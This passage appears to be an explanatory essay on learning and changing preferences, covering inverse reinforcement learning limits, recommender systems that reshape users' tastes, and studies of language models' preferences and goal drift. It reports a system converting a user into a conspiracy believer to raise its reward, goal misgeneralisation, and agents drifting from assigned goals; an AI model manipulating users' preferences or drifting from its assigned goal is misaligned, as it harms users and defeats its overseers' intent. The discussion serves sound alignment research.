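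In one model, a person learns which option she likes best while an observer tries to infer it from her choices. Her progress is measured by regret, the total reward she would have earned by always choosing the best option minus what she actually earned. In one version, an observer who knows only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero can do well by guessing that her favourite is whatever she chose last. On the model's scale, the total loss from acting on that guess exceeds her regret by at most 1.

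No method can guarantee that an observer learns how much better a viewer's favourite is than everything else. Suppose she tries comedies for a while and settles on thrillers. If thrillers are worth 10 to her, comedies might be worth 9 or 1, and she could end up watching only thrillers in either case. The difference matters when her streaming service runs out of thrillers.

In the other version, her estimates become accurate but she keeps making mistakes according to the exp(b · U) formula. If she settles at 73 per cent thrillers and b is 1, the observer can infer that thrillers are worth 1 more to her than comedies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the observer knows b, her average past choices reveal these differences in value with growing accuracy. He therefore learns more about her preferences than he would if she stopped making mistakes.

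Both versions assume that the viewer's reward function never changes. A viewer whose taste changed from comedies to thrillers could leave the same record, and either method would infer that she had always preferred thrillers.

### What watching people can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general limit in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). A person's behaviour depends on what he wants and on how he turns his wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a man eats cake every day. He might like cake and act on his wants, hate cake and always act against his wants, or want nothing and eat cake by reflex. All three theories predict the same behaviour, so watching him for longer can't show which is true.

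Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple theories isn't enough to rule out the second theory, because a procedure that always picks the worst option is about as simple as one that always picks the best. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), Armstrong and his co-authors write that nobody can learn both how rational an agent is and what it prefers from observation without normative assumptions.

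Asking the man what he wants doesn't avoid the result, because talking is behaviour too, and a perfectly perverse man would tell you the opposite of what he wanted you to know. We usually assume that other people are fairly competent and mostly honest. Evans and his colleagues make a similar assumption, since they consider only walkers who are trying to have a good lunch. These assumptions are reasonable, but they come from the designer, not the data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any list of known biases may leave out important ones.

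Knowing how someone discounts may not be enough to work out what is best for them. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in a 2024 paper on inverse reinforcement learning that the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. For example, suppose the present-biased person in the first section takes 10 units now. An observer who knows that her β is 0.6 still can't tell whether tomorrow's reward is worth 15 or 8 to her. Her long-run preferences favour waiting if it is worth 15, but not if it is worth 8.

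An observer could learn more by asking her a day earlier. She would then plan to wait for 15 but not for 8. A video service could ask people in the morning what they want to watch that evening and compare their answers with what they do watch.

### Watching more and enjoying it less

Companies have mostly moved in the other direction. According to Franklin and colleagues, many have dropped users' ratings from their recommender systems because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. That makes sense for a company that only wants to predict clicks. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), ask what happens to a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how much they use it.

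One model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open an app. Once the app is open, the user watches the next item if it tempts her impulsive self, whatever her reflective self thinks. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

Suppose the first ten videos of an evening are worth 3 each to the reflective self, later ones are worth nothing, and each video takes time she could have used for something worth 2. The reflective self would watch ten and stop, for a net gain of 10. But after the tenth, each later video has some chance p of drawing her in, so on average she watches p/(1 − p) more.

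| Chance that the next video tempts her | Average videos per session | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −8 |

As the videos become more tempting, she watches more and gains less. In the bottom row she would be better off not opening the app, and if she foresees this, her viewing falls from 14 videos to none. She quits cold turkey because the app has become harder to put down, whereas Becker and Murphy's smoker does so because a tax has made smoking less attractive.

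More viewing can also be good for her. If p stays at 0.5 and better programming makes the first twelve videos worth 3 each instead of the first ten, she watches 13 on average and her net gain rises from 8 to 10. A company that looked only at session length would prefer to raise p to 0.8, because she would then watch 14 on average.

In the phone-use experiment, people chose to limit their own apps, which suggests that the model describes something real. But the experiment also assumes that the planner has authority, since it measures welfare only by the reflective self's judgment.

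### Systems that change their users

In the platform model, what each of the user's two selves wants stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose actions change what the user wants. It models a person as having a different reward function in each state of mind, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. The reward function is whatever a good learning method would infer from her at that moment, so it can change because of hunger, a mood or a false belief as well as a change of taste.

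In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values being left alone at 10 a round and seeing the theories at −100. Showing them to him turns him into a believer, who values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for a round, he returns to his original values.

| Over ten rounds | Judged by Bob as he is in each round | Judged by Bob as he was | Judged by Bob as a believer |
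|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never show them | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it in each round, will convert him into a conspiracy theorist even if nobody intends it to. Converting him scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine. Over two rounds, conversion totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20, but over three rounds the totals are 100 and 30, so conversion scores higher whenever the system plans more than two rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period do roughly this.

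They also prove a more general version of this result for changes that can't be undone. If a person would be more satisfied on average after the change than she could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. For example, if she loses 200 units of satisfaction at first but her daily satisfaction then rises from 10 to 11, the gain offsets the loss after 200 days.

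Carroll and his colleagues compare eight definitions of what a system should maximise. Their results for an unconverted Bob depend heavily on which definition is used.

| What the system aims for | What happens to Bob | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in each round, as felt then | It converts him | It favours making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction as judged at the end | It converts him, even in one round | His earlier objections don't count |
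| Satisfaction by his initial preferences | It leaves him alone | It would keep an existing believer converted |
| Satisfaction by the preferences he would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on them |
| Satisfaction in each round, without altering how his preferences develop | It leaves him alone | It often rules out doing anything |
| Satisfaction in the next round only | It leaves him alone | It encourages clickbait |
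| Satisfaction by one chosen set of preferences | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| An outcome no worse than inaction by any preferences he could have | It leaves him alone | It often rules out doing anything |

The definitions either allow influence that people would object to or are so cautious that the system may be useless. Relying on a person's initial preferences can also change him, though it may seem the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he hasn't pursued it. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet. He then hates being one, but the system keeps him in poetry because it still evaluates his life by his earlier ambition.

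These are toy examples in which Carroll and colleagues give the system perfect knowledge of how people's preferences will change. The difficulty is more worrying because a real system would also have to learn how they change.

They give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants to be nudged whenever she is tired. Most people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same way.

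The self-control account suggests that it could help to know what a person would choose for a later date. If Diana, while tired, would ask for a nudge next week, she looks like the saver who wants to start saving next month. If Bob would refuse next week's conspiracy theories too, his conversion isn't a case of overcoming temptation. The numbers don't include this information because a person in a given state of mind is modelled as valuing an action in the same way whether it is due today or next week. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a person's views about changes in her own preferences.

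A designer could also replace the changing reward functions with a single, larger function that takes the person's state of mind as an input. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once the designer has chosen how to score whole histories, though the function may need to include everything that has happened so far. This is the same relabelling that an economist can use to keep tastes fixed, and it doesn't help the designer choose the scores.

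### Which changes should a system be allowed to cause?

A designer might treat every change in preferences as learning, so that the user's real preferences stay fixed and her later choices are better informed. This suits the viewer who discovers thrillers but fits Bob less well, because it would count his conversion to conspiracy theories as education. He objects to seeing them even if he would welcome them afterwards, which would be strange if he expected to learn the truth from them.

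Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are basic enough for an AI system to target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context. They think an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than match its user's preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because someone who hires a trainer expects some pushing, while someone who reads the news doesn't expect to be converted. The difficulty then is getting people to agree on the standards, which may be just as hard when the role is new.

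How a preference changes may matter as much as what it becomes. Franklin and colleagues point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. For instance, someone may be glad to learn to love opera through lessons but object to a hidden technique that had the same effect. Franklin and colleagues would treat induced addiction as manipulation, but not learning or deliberate work on one's own character. A researcher can therefore ask whether a person approves of how the preference changed, as well as whether they approve of the result.

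Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use similar ideas to limit how a system may try to improve a person's well-being. They describe preferences in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and cite Thaler and Shefrin's model as one way to represent them. They set five constraints. Roughly, the system must not put the person's layers of preference in conflict, leave her with outcomes she later rejects, shift her preferences too far, make her factual beliefs less accurate, or close off her options when it is unsure what she wants.

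The limit on shifting preferences compares the person with how she would have developed under some baseline, such as no system or a human tutor. If Δₜ is the gap between the two at time t, the rules are

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every t,

where B and δ are limits that somebody has to set. Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracy theories would have stayed at 0.1, but the system raises it to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so a B of 0.5 would forbid it. Kanwal and Tran intend the second rule to limit how fast preferences change, but as they write it, it limits only the size of the gap. A sudden jump of exactly δ would be allowed.

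Most of the constraints protect Bob less than one might hope. Requiring later approval doesn't help, because Bob approves once he has been converted. The rule about beliefs protects him if the conspiracy theories are false, and it still allows Diana's trainer to nudge her to exercise, because the nudge needn't mislead her. But it can't settle a case like that of the banker who adopts a teacher's worldview without making any factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran describe their proposal as a sketch and leave open what the limits and baseline should be and how to measure preferences. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

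### Agents with a reward written down

For some artificial agents, a researcher doesn't have to infer the reward function, because an engineer wrote it. A program learning to play a game might at first avoid a difficult manoeuvre and later use it constantly, while the points for winning stay the same. Stigler and Becker's account fits this case very well, because the program's skill works like consumption capital. The researcher can measure that skill separately and check that the reward hasn't changed, which nobody can do for a music lover. If an engineer later rewrites the reward function and retrains the program, the researcher also knows exactly when the reward changed.

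A trained program may end up pursuing something other than the intended goal, if doing so happened to earn the same reward in training. For example, a robot trained to collect coins that always lay at the right-hand end of a room might only have learned to go right. A fixed reward during training therefore doesn't prove that the finished program has fixed preferences of the kind the engineer intended.

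An artificial agent can also break its plans. Reinforcement learning agents usually discount future rewards exponentially or not at all, and either choice avoids the problem. But if an engineer gave an agent hyperbolic discounting, like Alice's in the donut example, it would set off for the cafe and then stop at the donut store.

A limited planning window can also make an agent change its plans. Suppose an agent plans only three days ahead, weights those days equally and can collect either 10 on day 3 or 15 on day 4. On day 0 it plans to collect the 10, because day 4 is outside its window. On day 1 the window includes day 4, so the agent switches to waiting for the 15. Its plans are time-inconsistent, as Strotz's result implies, because weights of one inside the window and zero outside it are not exponential. The inconsistency doesn't come from temptation, since the later plan is the more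 patient one.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Large language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody writes down the preferences of these models, so researchers have to infer them from the models' answers and actions, as they do with people.

In *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and tested whether a single utility function could account for the answers. More capable models gave more coherent answers. The researchers also found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made between sooner and later rewards.

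That looks like evidence of present bias, but it's weaker than similar evidence from people. GPT-4o answers a question about next month without having to wait a month, so the answers alone don't show that it would make a plan and then abandon it. It might also be reproducing the impatience in the human writing it learned from.

The wording and order of the questions also matter. Mazeika and his colleagues sensibly presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, but a model that always picked the first option would then appear indifferent. A utility function can therefore fit the combined answers well even when the model's individual answers depend on the order.

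In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (September 2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung asked Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Opus 4, which topics they preferred, and then observed which ones they chose when moving around a virtual environment. The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their choices, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. Their answers to a separate questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning.

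In a May 2025 technical report on goal drift, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether models keep a goal over long tasks by assigning them one and then exposing them to pressure towards competing goals. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. All the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as they became more inclined to continue patterns in the growing record of the task. Because the researchers assigned the goals, the results show how well the models follow instructions over time, not whether they have lasting preferences of their own. The much more capable models released since then may behave differently.

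Distinguishing drift from reversal could make such tests more informative. Suppose an agent told to cut a company's costs starts chasing sales instead. A researcher could stop it and ask what it should do in the next stage of the task. If it chose cutting costs but kept chasing sales in the current stage, and repeated this in the next stage, it would resemble the saver who always wants to start next month. If it chose sales for the next stage too, it would look more as if its goal had changed or it had misread something. The researcher could also let it remove the option of chasing sales in advance.

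Even a clear reversal wouldn't show that an AI model contained a planner and a doer. When an AI model departs from a goal its developer set, Shefrin and Thaler's bank is a closer comparison, because the owner and the loan officer are separate parties. The planner-doer model fits more literally when an engineer builds a system from two parts, one that sets limits for the whole task and one that picks whichever action scores highest right now. The engineer could copy Shefrin and Thaler's guilt by subtracting a penalty from the second part's reward. In their model, though, guilt does harm by reducing the doer's enjoyment, and a lower score does the same harm only if the program enjoys something.
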